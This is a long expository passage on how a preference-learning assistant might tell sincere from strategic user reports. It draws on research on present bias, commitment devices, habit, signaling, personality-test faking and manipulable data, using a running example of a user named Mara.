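This evidence could be much stronger than a say-do gap. Suppose 60% of strategic users swing this way and only 5% of sincere users do, perhaps by mistake. The likelihood ratio is then 12, which would raise the probability that a user is strategic from 20% to 75%. These shares are invented, but a ratio this high is possible only if few sincere users show the behavior, and many of them show a say-do gap.

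The same change in a report can mean different things under different rules. Zawojska and Krawczyk describe two ways of using people's answers about how much they would pay, which reward opposite misreports. The table includes both:

| How the learner or authority uses reports | What a strategic person does |
|---|---|
| One person's report alone sets that person's feed | Reports what they want, unless they are guarding against temptation |
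| The feed is the average of everyone's reports | Exaggerates away from the others' reports, and usually less as their own weight grows |
| People vote yes or no on one project, under the four conditions | Votes truthfully, however much influence they have |
| The option with the most votes wins, out of three or more | May abandon a favorite that seems certain to lose |
| The total people say they would pay decides whether a project happens | Overstates if they want the project |
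| What people say they would pay sets their own bills | Understates |

People respond to the rule they think they face. Cen and colleagues changed participants' behavior with a few words of instruction, while the player kept choosing songs at random. If Mara wrongly believes that her assistant ignores requests above 70%, she may report 70% when she needs 80%. The assistant would then see less exaggeration than its actual rule predicts and might overestimate her honesty. Designers therefore need to explain the rule clearly or ask users how they think it works.

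One change by one person wouldn't settle much either, because people's answers can vary even when their leverage stays the same, as they did in the kidney experiment by Keswani and colleagues. The assistant would need to switch Mara's situation back and forth several times, and she might notice and start giving the same figure every time. A platform could avoid this by randomly assigning leverage across thousands of users, but it would learn only how much reports change on average. Cen and colleagues could not tell how many of their participants had behaved strategically, and the assistant could not tell from other users' average whether Mara was one of those whose reports had changed.

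## Do weak will, habit and aspiration leave marks of their own?

A learner can look for strategic misreporting by varying a report's influence, and it could also look for signs that a gap is sincere. If weak will, habit and aspiration each produce a recognizable pattern, the assistant could check whether Mara's reading shows one.

Finding a pattern wouldn't rule out exaggeration, since she could be both giving in to clips and exaggerating. But the size of the pattern would help the assistant estimate how much of her 30-point gap comes from lapses and how much is still unexplained.

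### Plans that reverse as temptation nears

*Present bias* is giving extra weight to whatever happens now over everything that happens later. Suppose a long article costs Mara 4 units of effort while she reads it and gives her 6 units of benefit later, while a clip costs nothing and gives nothing. Anything in the future counts half. On Sunday she thinks about reading the article on Monday. The effort and the benefit are both in the future, so both count half:

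½ × (6 − 4) = +1

She plans to read it. On Monday evening the effort is immediate and counts in full, while the benefit still counts half:

½ × 6 − 4 = −1

She watches clips instead, although neither the article nor her information about it has changed. On Tuesday she can just as sincerely plan to read it on Wednesday.

Among articles with the same benefit, she breaks her plans only for those that take between 3 and 6 units of effort. If an article took less, she would read it even on the night, and if it took more, she would not plan to read it. The assistant could test for this by asking her to make the same choice twice, once in advance and once on the night, since someone content with clips would choose the same way both times. The choice should affect only her own feed, or she might ask for long articles in advance to offset her housemates.

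In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin looked for such reversals among 1,777 current and former clients of a rural bank in the Philippines. They asked people to choose between 200 pesos now and a larger sum in a month. Ten to fifteen minutes later, they offered the same sums in six and seven months. About 27.5% of the clients were more patient about the distant choice than the near one, as present bias predicts. But 19.8% were more patient about the near choice.

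Ashraf and colleagues think the second kind of reversal is mostly noise. If noise shifts answers in both directions equally often, it could explain about 20 of the 27.5 points, leaving about 8% of clients whose reversals reflect something more. Women in a high-income month who expected a low-income one six months later were also more likely to be patient now and impatient later, perhaps because they would need the money more then.

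A single reversal is therefore weak evidence about one person. Mara might plan to read an article, come home with a headache and sensibly choose clips instead. The assistant would need to compare her plans with her choices over many evenings and count the changes in both directions. If she often abandons articles for clips but rarely does the reverse, random changes of mood are a poor explanation.

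### Willingness to bind oneself

People who expect to give in to temptation may want a *commitment device*, an arrangement by which they restrict or penalize their own later choices. On Sunday, Mara would immediately give as much as 1 unit for a lock that blocked clips on Monday. Someone content to watch clips would give nothing for it.

After their survey, Ashraf and colleagues offered 710 of the clients a savings account that locked their money until a date or an amount they had chosen, and 202 opened one. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was its main attraction. Women who had shown the present-biased reversal were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open one, a weakly significant difference. For men, the difference was 4.6 points and not significant. Opposite reversals did not predict who opened an account, which suggests that the present-biased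 ones weren't all noise. But the researchers had also asked about rice and about ice cream, which they picked because it is tempting, and those answers did not significantly predict who opened an account.

After a year, average savings at the bank had grown 81 percentage points more among clients offered the account than in the control group. About half the accounts still held only the minimum opening deposit.

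A woman might also open a locked account to keep her savings away from her husband or other relatives. Ashraf and colleagues doubt this was the main reason, since married women were no more likely than single women to open one and wives usually manage the household money in that region. They could not rule it out, because most single women there live with extended family. A saver with this motive would be sincere but not weak-willed. Mara might likewise ask to lock a shared feed at 80% to keep her housemates from changing it.

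Gym memberships show how expensive a sincere but mistaken plan can be. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs for three years. Members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went about 4.3 times a month, so they paid over $17 a visit. They could have paid $10 a visit with a ten-visit pass, which would have saved them an average of $600 over their membership.

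DellaVigna and Malmendier think most health club members who chose a flat fee expected to go more often than they did. In a separate survey, health club users at a California mall predicted 9.5 visits in the next month, while members in the New England data averaged 4.17. A flat fee can also serve as a commitment device, since it makes each further visit free. But someone who chose it because they knew their own weakness should have known they would put off canceling too, and members let an average of 2.31 full months pass between their last visit and the end of their contract, at a cost of $187. Pressure from sales staff could explain many of the same results, though not the optimistic forecasts.

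If members did overestimate themselves, they were sincere about their plans. Their spending is evidence of that sincerity, but not evidence that they would go. DellaVigna and Malmendier point out that anyone who saw only the contracts would have concluded that these members went at least twice a week.

The closest evidence to Mara's case concerns phones. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, some of whom could set limits on their own future screen time. The limits substantially reduced their social media use, by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks according to REDEF's *Economists know how to break your phone addiction*. Participants had little to gain from setting a limit they didn't want, beyond pleasing the researchers. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31%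 of social media use. Because that figure is an average, Mara's own share could be anything from zero to most of her evening use.

### People who commit to opposite things

These studies mostly offered people restrictions in one direction, but *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) tested both. The researchers offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between an unconditional $80 and $80 only if they went at least a certain number of times in four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more, so the obvious reason to choose it was to push oneself to go. Even so, 64% chose it when the target was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12 and 32% when it was 16.

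The researchers then offered the same people $80 only if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, depending on the threshold. Nearly half of those who had accepted a contract to go more also accepted the contract to go less at the same threshold. Accepting both makes no sense as a way of controlling oneself, because at the 12-visit threshold it means agreeing to lose $80 for going 11 times and also for going 12 times.

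Carelessness doesn't seem to explain these choices. Only 3.5% of participants failed the attention check, and excluding people who failed a check or made an obviously bad choice barely changed the results. Participants also understood which contract was which, since those who expected to go often thought they were more likely to meet the contract to go more and less likely to meet the contract to go less. Carrera and colleagues suggest that people misjudged what the contracts were worth or felt some pressure to accept them. At the 12-visit threshold, only about a quarter of all participants wanted the contract to go more and refused the contract to go less.

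Carrera and colleagues also had a subtler measure of how much people wanted to change. Suppose someone expects to go to the gym 8 times and can buy a reward of an extra $1 per visit. The reward should be worth about $8 to them, so if they would pay $10, the additional $2 suggests they value being pushed to go. On average, participants valued the push at between $1.78 and $3.00 for each extra visit. But 34% of the individual measurements were negative, which would mean the person wanted to go less. Most of those were probably errors, so the measure is informative about a group but unreliable for one person.

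The two measures also disagreed. The researchers told some participants how often they had gone to the gym in the past and that its members tended to overestimate their visits. These participants then placed a higher value on being pushed to go, as one would expect of people who had just learned about their own weakness. But they were 8 percentage points less likely to accept the contracts to go more. They may have realized how easily they could miss the target. Of the people who wanted the 12-visit contract and received it, 35% missed it.

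People with severely weak will may also have no interest in commitment if they underestimate their weakness. Carrera and colleagues estimated from participants' forecasts and visits that participants gave later benefits an average weight of 0.55 but believed they gave them 0.84. If Mara is like them, the article's 6 units of benefit are worth 0.55 × 6 = 3.3 on the night, less than the 4 units of effort, so she skips it. On Sunday, she expects the benefits to be worth 0.84 × 6, or about 5, on the night, so she thinks she will read the article and sees no need for a lock.

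Someone who accepts a penalty and then fails may also be sincere. *When Commitment Fails* describes an experiment in which low-income people chose their own savings plan and their own penalty for falling behind. Average savings rose considerably, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money. This may be because they chose penalties too small to overcome the temptation. In the original example, Mara is 1 unit better off on Monday night if she skips the article. A penalty she pays later counts half as much to her that night, so it has to be more than 2 units to change her mind. If she sets it at 1.5, she will skip the article and pay the penalty.

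If the assistant offers Mara a lock, it should therefore also offer the opposite one, because accepting a minimum of 80% long articles means little if she would also accept a maximum of 80%.

### Actions that outlast their reward

A habitual action should continue after the reason for it has gone. David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues tested this in 2011 by giving people in a cinema either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who didn't usually eat popcorn at the movies ate less when it was stale, but those who usually did ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, even though they disliked it. These habitual eaters did eat less of the stale popcorn when they had to use their non-dominant hand, which interrupted the automatic movement, or when they were in a meeting room, where nothing reminded them of a cinema.

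The assistant could run a similar test on Mara's clips. If it showed her duller clips for a week and she opened just as many, their quality would not seem to be what draws her. If it moved the clips to another screen, one tap away, and she opened far fewer, the usual screen had probably been prompting her to open them, since someone who really wants clips should soon find them again.

Neither result would be conclusive. People taste stale popcorn immediately, but Mara has to open a clip to find out it is dull, and she may keep opening them hoping for a better one. She may also open fewer after the move because the new screen is inconvenient. A habit does not show that her report is honest, either. Suppose her share of long articles rises from 50% to 60% when the clips move, and stays there. Habit may then explain 10 points of the gap, but the assistant still has to explain the other 20.

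Researchers also study habits by paying people to change a behavior and tracking what they do after the payments stop. Charness and Gneezy (2009), in *Incentives to Exercise*, paid people to go to a gym several times in one month and found that attendance rose markedly afterwards. Allcott and colleagues found that temporary payments for using social media less also had lasting effects, and took this as evidence that social media are habit-forming.

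Lasting effects may also occur because people discover what they like by trying it. Someone paid to exercise for a month may find that they enjoy it, and someone paid to stay off Instagram may find that they don't miss it. Their later behavior is then good evidence of what they want, whereas behavior that persists out of habit may not be. Making the activity slightly worse could help to tell these causes apart, since people who do it for enjoyment should cut back more than people who do it automatically.

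### Effort, cost and a narrowing gap

Someone who aspires to be a reader should be making some effort to become one. Mara might open long articles and give up halfway, return to one the next day, or look up a term she didn't understand. A learner that counts only finished articles would record all of these as failures. If she is content with clips and exaggerating, she has little reason to keep starting articles she doesn't want to finish.

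The same is true of spending money or time. If Mara pays for a magazine subscription or gives up an evening for a reading group, she probably cares more about reading than someone who only typed a number into a settings page. How strongly this suggests she cares depends on what else she gets from it, since she may go to the reading group for the company or pay for the magazine because her housemates admire it. But accepting a reward for her effort does not count against her, because aspirants often need one.

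The gap should also shrink if she succeeds, but the assistant has to check whether her reading or her report changed. Suppose long articles rise from 50% to 65% of her reading over six months while her report stays at 80%. She seems to be moving toward what she said she wanted, though the rise could also have causes unrelated to aspiration, such as a quieter job or better articles in her feed. If her report instead falls to 65% while her reading stays at 50%, the gap shrinks by the same amount, but she may have given up, learned something about herself or stopped exaggerating.

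The main objection to this test is that many people with sincere aspirations fail. Even with $80 at stake, more than a third of Carrera and colleagues' participants missed a target they had said they wanted. Many smokers who want to quit also relapse.

Failure should therefore count for much less than success. Suppose 80% of users with a gap like Mara's are sincere, that 30% of sincere users narrow it within six months by changing their behavior, and that 5% of strategic users do, for unrelated reasons. These shares are invented, but they show the asymmetry:

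- **If her behavior moves toward her report,** the odds that she is sincere rise from 4 to 1 to 24 to 1, or from 80% to 96%.
- **If it doesn't,** the odds fall to about 3 to 1, or 75%.

A learner that treated six months without progress as proof of a lie would be wrong about most of the people it accused.

### If a threat would stop it, did the person want it?

In *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan takes a much harder view of people who say they want to change. Economists say that someone who doesn't buy a car faces a constraint if he can't afford it, and is acting on a preference if he wants other things more. Caplan argues that most mental illnesses are unusual preferences. In his view, a paralyzed man faces a constraint, but an alcoholic prefers drinking to a career or a stable family. He says alcoholics seldom admit this because expressing regret is "an excellent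 way to deflect social and legal sanctions". He is in effect treating the gap between what they say and what they do as strategic misreporting.

For unclear cases, Caplan proposes the Gun-to-the-Head Test. If changing someone's incentives changes what they do, they could have acted differently all along and preferred not to. Pointing a gun at a paralyzed man won't make him walk, but it may well make an alcoholic put down the glass. Much milder incentives often work too. Caplan cites research showing that people buy less of a hard drug when its price rises, and that many heavy users will abstain for a moderate payment.

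In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander replies with the case of a man who stops drinking and goes to Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years. After one very bad day he drinks heavily, and he is so ashamed that he attempts suicide. When he recovers, he goes back to his meetings. Anyone who calls his regret a cover story has to believe that he spent years on a deception to excuse one night that few people would have blamed him for. The argument is strong in a case like his because of how much effort he made and how much he suffered. It is weaker for someone who only says that they would like to drink less.

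Caplan answered that heavy drinkers use "I have a disease" so casually that they don't experience it as deception, much as people turn down a party by saying they can't come. That may be true of some drinkers, but drinkers who believe what they say are not misreporting strategically. He also argued that remorse does not prove illness, since people feel remorse about many things they chose to do. But Alexander's patient can be sincere without being ill, and a learner needs to know only whether he means it when he asks for help to stay sober.

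Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, argues that Caplan's test would classify symptoms of physical illness as preferences too. At gunpoint, someone with a chest infection could hold back a cough, someone with shingles could stop scratching, and someone with a migraine would stand in a bright, noisy room. By Caplan's test, then, a cough is a preference for coughing, and a migraine is a preference for lying in the dark. Caplan responds that physical illness usually also limits what people can do, and that he can lift less weight when he is sick. Alexander thinks this misses what is bad about the flu, since hardly anyone with the flu worries about how much they can lift.

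Alexander prefers to distinguish goals, which people want to have, from urges, which they would rather be without. He imagines that the brain compares their strengths and acts on the strongest. In his example, a man's goal of staying sober has a strength of 100 and his urge to drink 200, so he drinks. A drug brings the urge down to 180. New friends at Alcoholics Anonymous, therapy and his employer's threat to fire him raise the goal to 150, but he still drinks. He then puts $20,000 at stake and reads a book on self-control, which together add 40. Now the goal is stronger, 190 to 180, and he stays sober until a friend dies and he stops going to meetings.

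The numbers are only illustrative, and Alexander doesn't claim that human brains work exactly like this. But the example shows how incentives can change someone's behavior without revealing which side they are on. The employer's threat and the $20,000 both helped him do what he already wanted.

Caplan insists that people either wanted to do something or had to, with nothing in between. Alexander replies in *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness* with the example of a runner who normally stops at 5 kilometers. Under threat of death he manages 6, then 7, and with his family's lives also at stake, 7.1. He can't reach 7.2. Caplan's test makes falling short of 7.1 a preference and falling short of 7.2 a constraint, though the same exhaustion causes both. Difficulty seems to increase gradually until no incentive is large enough.

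Alexander acknowledges that his distinction also has problems. A gay person in a strict religious community may sincerely wish to be straight, and someone of normal weight may wish to be dangerously thin. People can disown a desire because of pressure from others, so a learner should not help suppress every desire that someone disowns.

Caplan also argues that if people were divided against themselves, stickK, a website that sells commitment contracts, would be a technology giant. But demand would probably be weak even if people were divided, because those who overestimate their willpower see no need for such contracts, and those who know their weakness may fear losing their money.

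Caplan and Alexander agree on more than they seem to. Caplan asks whether Alexander would treat a patient differently if the patient said, "I've gotten tired of my self-destructive preferences, please help me". A learner could help that patient without deciding whether they have a disease.

### What a response to incentives can show

If Mara reads a long article when the assistant offers her a reward, she was able to read it, and the smallest reward that works shows roughly how strongly she was drawn to the alternative. It does not show whether she wanted to resist. Compare the present-biased Mara with one who is content with clips and gets only 3 units of later benefit from the same article, but gives the future its full weight:

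| | Mara who gives in to clips | Mara who is content with clips |
|---|---|---|
| Effort now | 4 | 4 |
| Benefit later | 6 | 3 |
| Weight on later benefits | Half | Full |
| Value of reading, on the night | ½ × 6 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Value of reading, planned in advance | ½ × (6 − 4) = +1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Immediate reward needed to make her read | More than 1 | More than 1 |
| Later reward needed to make her read | More than 2 | More than 1 |

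Both Maras skip the article on the night, and both would start reading for the same immediate reward. Caplan's test therefore treats them alike, but only the second is doing what she would have chosen in advance. To tell them apart, the assistant has to vary when the choice is made and when the reward arrives. The first Mara chooses the article when she plans ahead, and she needs a larger reward if it comes later. In practice her choices would be noisy, and the assistant would first have to know how much she benefits or compare immediate and later rewards many times.

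None of the marks belongs to only one cause:

| Mark | What it supports | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing long articles in advance and clips on the night | Present bias | Noise, tiredness, new information, changes in income when the choice is about money |
| Accepting a lock or penalty | Wanting to bind oneself | Misjudging the offer, social pressure, keeping control from relatives or housemates |
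| Paying for a plan and not using it | Sincere overconfidence | Sales pressure, wanting to look good |
| Continuing when the reward gets worse | Habit | Hoping for something better, having no alternative |
| Continuing after payments stop | A new habit | Discovering that one enjoys it |
| Effort and cost | Aspiration | Company, admiration, other rewards |
| Behavior moving toward the report | Aspiration, or growing self-control | More free time, better options |
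| Behavior changing under a threat or reward | Being able to act differently at that price | Weak will, pain, habit and contented preference alike |

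## What happens once people know how they are being checked?

Suppose Mara wants 50% long articles and reports 80% to counter her housemates. She then learns that the assistant discounts any report more than 10 points above the share in a person's reading history, so long articles must make up at least 70% of hers. If half of the last 100 items she opened were long articles, she can open another 67 and close them at once, which makes 117 out of 167, or 70%. At three seconds each, that takes less than four minutes. If the assistant counts minutes instead of clicks, she can leave a long article open while she cooks.

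She now chooses what to open partly for its effect on the assistant, just as she chose the figure of 80%. Her reading has therefore become a second report, and a match between the two is no longer good evidence that either is true. This is *mimicry*, in which a strategic reporter produces the behavior that a cross-check treats as a sign of sincerity.

A sincere Mara who wants 80% and gives in to clips has a similar motive, because the assistant would discount her honest report too. She might pad her record in the same way, or watch her clips in another app. The assistant would then see 70% from both Maras. It would also stop learning when the sincere one gives in, which it needs to know to help her. The users who still showed a gap might mostly be people who didn't know about the rule or didn't bother to get around it, and many of them would be honest.

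### Data that hold for only one algorithm

Platforms usually assume that skipping a video shows what a user thinks of it, whichever algorithm recommended it. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, examine what goes wrong when this assumption is false. They compare a naive user, who reacts to each item on its merits, with a strategic user, who also considers what the algorithm will show next.

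In their example, someone enjoys four in five horror films and one in five comedies. The platform recognizes only three kinds of viewer: horror fans, comedy fans and people who will watch anything. If the viewer is naive and clicks on every film they like, including a few comedies, the platform decides that they will watch anything and recommends an even mix. They then enjoy half of what they see:

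0.5 × 4/5 + 0.5 × 1/5 = 1/2

A strategic viewer ignores even the comedies they like. The platform then classifies them as a horror fan and makes 99% of its recommendations horror, and the viewer enjoys nearly four in five of those recommendations. The platform also does better, since its goal is clicks and it gets more of them.

The platform can run into trouble when it uses the same data to plan a change. Suppose it considers recommending fewer films that it rates as toxic, including many of the viewer's favorite horror films. The viewer's records show no interest in comedies, so the platform predicts fewer clicks. But the viewer might respond by clicking on the comedies they had been ignoring, and clicks might rise. Cen and colleagues proved that such reversals can happen, and that even a tiny change to an algorithm can make a platform's predictions badly wrong, however detailed its models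 of users are. But if users are naive, sufficiently detailed models keep the predictions accurate.

A more detailed model can backfire when users are strategic. If the platform adds a category that fits the viewer's selective clicking better but leads to a worse feed, the viewer has to distort their clicks further to avoid being placed in that category.

Adding a cross-check also changes the algorithm. Before launching one, designers might find that strategic users are twice as likely as sincere users to show a large gap. That ratio may not hold once the check is announced, so designers would have to measure it again among people who know about the check.

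### Marks that cost too much to copy

Some behavior is harder to fake than opening an article. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when behavior that people can choose still reveals something about them. He called such behavior a *signal*, and he called an observable trait that a person cannot change, such as age, an *index*.

In Spence's example, employers cannot tell which workers produce 2 and which produce 1. Education teaches nothing useful, but y units of it cost the less productive workers y and the more productive workers only y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers stay away if

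2 − y < 1, so y must be more than 1

and the more productive workers get the education if

2 − y/2 > 1, so y must be less than 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which explains Spence's Nobel Prize, says that signaling works only if its cost differs enough among the people who might do it.

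A mark of sincerity has to meet the same condition, so strategic people must lose more from it than they gain from being believed, and sincere people must lose less than they gain. Suppose the assistant believes Mara's 80% only if she accepts a limit on clips. She loses 1 from the limit if she sincerely wants fewer clips, perhaps because she will miss a few good ones, but she loses 4 if she enjoys clips and is exaggerating.

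| What being believed is worth | Sincere Mara | Strategic Mara |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Declines | Declines |
| 3 | Accepts and gains 2 | Declines, because she would lose 1 |
| 6 | Accepts and gains 5 | Accepts and gains 2 |

The limit separates the two Maras only if being believed is worth between 1 and 4, so the check becomes less reliable as her report gains influence over the shared feed. Suppose each point the feed moves toward what she wants is worth 0.3 to her. If being believed moves it by 10 points, that is worth 3, and only the sincere Mara accepts the limit. If the assistant doubles the weight of her report, the feed moves by 20 points, which is worth 6. Both Maras then accept, so the check fails when a false report would do the most damage to her housemates.

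The assistant could respond with a stricter limit. If doubling the strictness doubles the burden, the burden is 2 for the sincere Mara and would be 8 for the strategic Mara, so only the sincere one accepts, even if being believed is worth 6. But the honest user then bears twice the burden to prove the same thing.

In Spence's model, such costs can leave everyone worse off. If half the workers belong to each group and employers ignore education, they pay everyone the average of 1.5. If employers instead require an education level between 1 and 2 for the higher wage, the less productive workers get 1, while the more productive get 2 but have less than 1.5 left after paying for their education. A check on Mara's report differs in that her housemates gain if it stops her from exaggerating.

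### When some people are better at gaming the measure

The limit on clips works in theory because its burden is 1 for every sincere user and 4 for every strategic user. Real users differ in other ways. A sincere user who watches clips with her children may find the limit a heavy burden, while a strategic user who is about to go on holiday may hardly notice it.

In *Muddled Information* (2019), Frankel and Kartik study signals sent by people who differ in their *natural action*, which is what they would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and their *gaming ability*, which is how easily they can do more than that. Their slides, *Improving Information*, include skill, willingness to cheat and private gain from a better result under gaming ability. An observer who sees only one action cannot tell whether natural action or gaming ability produced it. As the stakes rise, the action reveals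 more about gaming ability and less about what the person would naturally do.

A simple version of their later model shows how this happens:

observed reading = natural reading + weight × gaming ability

The weight is how far one more point of observed reading moves the assistant's estimate of what the person wants. Suppose long articles naturally make up 50% of Mara's reading and her gaming ability is 40, while her neighbor's figures are 60% and 10. With a weight of 0.1, the observed shares are 54% for Mara and 61% for the neighbor, which is the right order. With a weight of 0.5, they are 70% and 65%, so Mara appears keener on long articles than her neighbor, who naturally reads more of them.

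Higher stakes can also make a measure more predictive. In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) studied a Brazilian exam that originally measured the quality of high schools. Federal universities began using it for admissions at different times, so similar students took the same exam with little or a lot at stake. Where universities had adopted it, the correlation between scores and whether students later stayed in college and graduated rose by roughly 10% to 30%. The score gap between private and public school students also grew by about 10%, probably in part because private schools offer more test preparation.

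The students who prepared best improved in a broad range of skills useful at college, so their gaming ability was partly an ability to learn. Mara's ability to open and close 67 articles has little to do with wanting to read them. If the assistant could require her to read them, it might learn more from the extra effort, since people who like long articles would find reading them easier.

### Faking on personality tests

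Applicants who take a personality test for a job or a course know that their answers count, and they usually have a good idea of which answers look best. *Testing personality in student selection* (Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer, 2025) compared how 448 applicants for teacher training in Austria answered the same questions twice, first in a voluntary study that could not affect their admission and then in the entrance exam. Their average score for emotional stability rose from 3.48 to 3.97 on a five-point scale, or by more than 0.9 standard deviations. Their scores for conscientiousness, openness, extraversion and agreeableness rose by 0.19 to 0.33.

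Some applicants had probably given flattering answers the first time too, so the increases may understate the total distortion. It was also hard to predict who would inflate their answers, since age, gender, intelligence, personality and views of the exam together explained no more than 6.7% of the variation in inflation for any trait. A university could subtract the average increase from everyone's score, but the ranking would stay the same, and applicants who had moved up by faking more than the rest would keep their places.

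These results are broadly in line with earlier ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) cites three reviews that compared real job applicants with other people and found average differences of 0.30, 0.53 and 0.70 standard deviations. In experiments on faking, scores rose by 0.50 in comparisons of different people and 0.70 in comparisons of the same people.

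Martínez and Salgado also examined tests that make faking harder by asking people to choose between equally flattering statements. These tests reduce faking but do not eliminate it, and how much remains depends heavily on the format. For conscientiousness, faking had an effect of 1.27 standard deviations when people had to rate all the options in a set against one another, so that scoring higher on one trait meant scoring lower on others. The effect was 0.49 in formats that only partly tied the scores together.

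An assistant could similarly ask Mara to choose between long articles and something equally respectable, such as history podcasts. That would help if she were exaggerating to look thoughtful, but not much if she were exaggerating to change what the feed shows her, because she would still know which answer gets her more articles.

Researchers disagree about whether faking makes personality tests worse at predicting performance. Martínez and Salgado conclude that it does. Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018), in *The “g” in Faking*, start from a review that found no such effect, and suggest that this is because faking well takes cognitive ability. An employer may not mind hiring a clever faker, but a learner trying to find out what people value can't infer that from their skill at faking.

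Some researchers look for signs of faking in behavior that test-takers may not think to control. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, for example, uses response times. If test-takers learned this, they could start controlling how quickly they answer.

### Feigned symptoms and coaching

People who claim compensation for a brain injury may exaggerate their symptoms, and psychologists have developed tests to detect this. In *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment*, Rüsseler, Brett and colleagues (2008) note that lawyers in these cases routinely coach clients on how to approach the tests.

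General coaching seems to help people feign less than one might expect. *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury* reports that tests for feigning mostly hold up when people are only warned that some of the tests may be designed to catch them. In that study, a cutoff for unusually slow reactions caught 83% of the people feigning and wrongly flagged nobody.

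One reason may be that people who feign a problem often overdo it. In *The Development of an Embedded Figures Test*, healthy volunteers pretended to have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) while looking for shapes hidden in larger patterns. They made more errors than real patients, though in some comparisons they answered faster. The researchers coached some of the volunteers, for example by telling them the diagnostic criteria, but found no significant difference between the three pretending groups.

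Much less is known about people who understand a particular test and how psychologists score it. Someone who knew the cutoff for reaction times could try to stay just under it. Mara is closer to this position than most claimants are. A claimant may take a test once, but she can change her reading every day and watch what happens to her feed. She might find the cutoff this way, without a lawyer telling her what it is.

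### Using older behavior

The assistant could compare Mara's report with what she read last year, before anyone knew that reading would be used to check reports. In Spence's terms, that reading is an index, because she can no longer change it. It can still mislead the assistant, since she may have chosen what to read in order to influence an earlier algorithm.

Using old records is also unfair to people who have changed. Suppose long articles made up 50% of Mara's reading last year, and she has since raised that to 75%. If she now reports 80%, her gap is 5 points by her current reading and 30 by last year's. An assistant using last year's record would treat her like someone who was exaggerating by 30 points, and nothing she did now could correct that record.

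This defense works only once. After the assistant has used people's old behavior against them, they know that what they do today may count later and can start preparing. The assistant could then judge them on a long period instead of a single week, which would force mimics to keep pretending for longer. But the same rule would make people who had changed wait longer for the assistant to believe them. Delaying the use of new data may not discourage mimicry much either. Cen and colleagues assume that people think about how a platform uses their data but pay little attention to when the effects will arrive.

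### Keeping the check secret or changing it

People cannot easily mimic a mark they don't know about, but they can often work out what it is. If Mara's report counts for less every time she spends an evening on clips, she will probably notice. In a scenario Cen and colleagues describe, Facebook finds that people are choosing their likes strategically, so it starts tracking how long they pause on each post. People learn this and begin to control their scrolling too. Facebook can then no longer rely on the new measure, and it has lost some of its users' trust. Participants in the music-player experiment also adjusted their behavior when they heard that listening time counted.

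Secret checks also threaten privacy, because the most useful evidence is what people do not realize the system is recording. An honest user who fails one cannot explain or challenge the result.

The assistant could instead announce several possible checks and choose one at random each week. Suppose the five checks are reading time, saved articles, searches, subscriptions and how often Mara returns to an unfinished piece. Faking each one takes her 1 unit of effort, and she passes if she has faked the one the assistant picks. If being believed is worth 3 units of effort to her, each extra item she fakes adds a one-in-five chance of gaining 3, or 0.6 on average. That is less than the effort it takes, so she fakes none. If being believed is worth 6, each item adds 1.2, so she fakes all five. Random checks make mimicry take more effort, and they can survive repeated use because they don't depend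 on secrecy. But like the limit on clips, they fail when the stakes are high enough. They also give sincere people more ways to fail, since many keen readers never save an article.

*Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) shows that a decision-maker can learn more from someone by limiting how much she sees of what they send. Frankel and Kartik find in *Muddled Information* that showing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the original one. If Mara's housemates could also see her reading history, she would have another reason to stage it. Keeping it from them would protect her and might give the assistant a more accurate record.

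### Requiring a costly mark

If a mark is harder for strategic people to produce than for sincere people, it can still separate the two groups when everyone knows how it works. In Spence's model, the separation can also survive repeated use, because each new group of workers behaves as employers expect and so confirms their beliefs. The separation breaks down if the stakes rise or if strategic people find an easier way to produce the mark.

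The limit on clips leaves a strategic Mara worse off by 4 only if she goes without them. If she can watch them on a second account, it might leave her worse off by just 0.5, and she would accept the limit even when being believed is worth only 3 to her. Cen and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of people keeping two YouTube accounts, one for junk and one for healthier videos. People may also buy a ready-made mark, as some have bought letters supporting a religious exemption.

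A cash deposit is a poor substitute for a limit on clips. Putting up $20 is easier for a rich person who exaggerates than for a poor person who is sincere, so a deposit may separate people by income more than by sincerity. A limit is better targeted because how hard it is to accept depends on how much someone wants what they give up. But people with weak will can find it painful to give up things they sincerely want to avoid, so the person who most wants help with clips may also find the first week without them hardest.

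### Relying on the check less

Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) instead suggests that if people distort their behavior because the learner relies on it, the learner can rely on it less.

Suppose natural reading and gaming ability are unrelated, and each varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 points. Before anyone games the record, one more point of observed reading means one more point of natural reading, so the assistant's designers give reading a weight of 1. People respond, and the designers estimate the relationship again from the new data. In this example, each estimate is

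new weight = 1 / (1 + old weight²)

The second weight is therefore 0.5. People do less gaming when the weight is 0.5, so the next estimate is 0.8. The following two are 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight eventually settles near 0.68. At that point, the designers are making the best use of the data they have.

Frankel and Kartik proved that, in models of this kind, designers get the most accurate results by committing to put less weight on the data than they would where the process settles. This slightly underuses the data, but makes them more informative because people have less reason to distort them.

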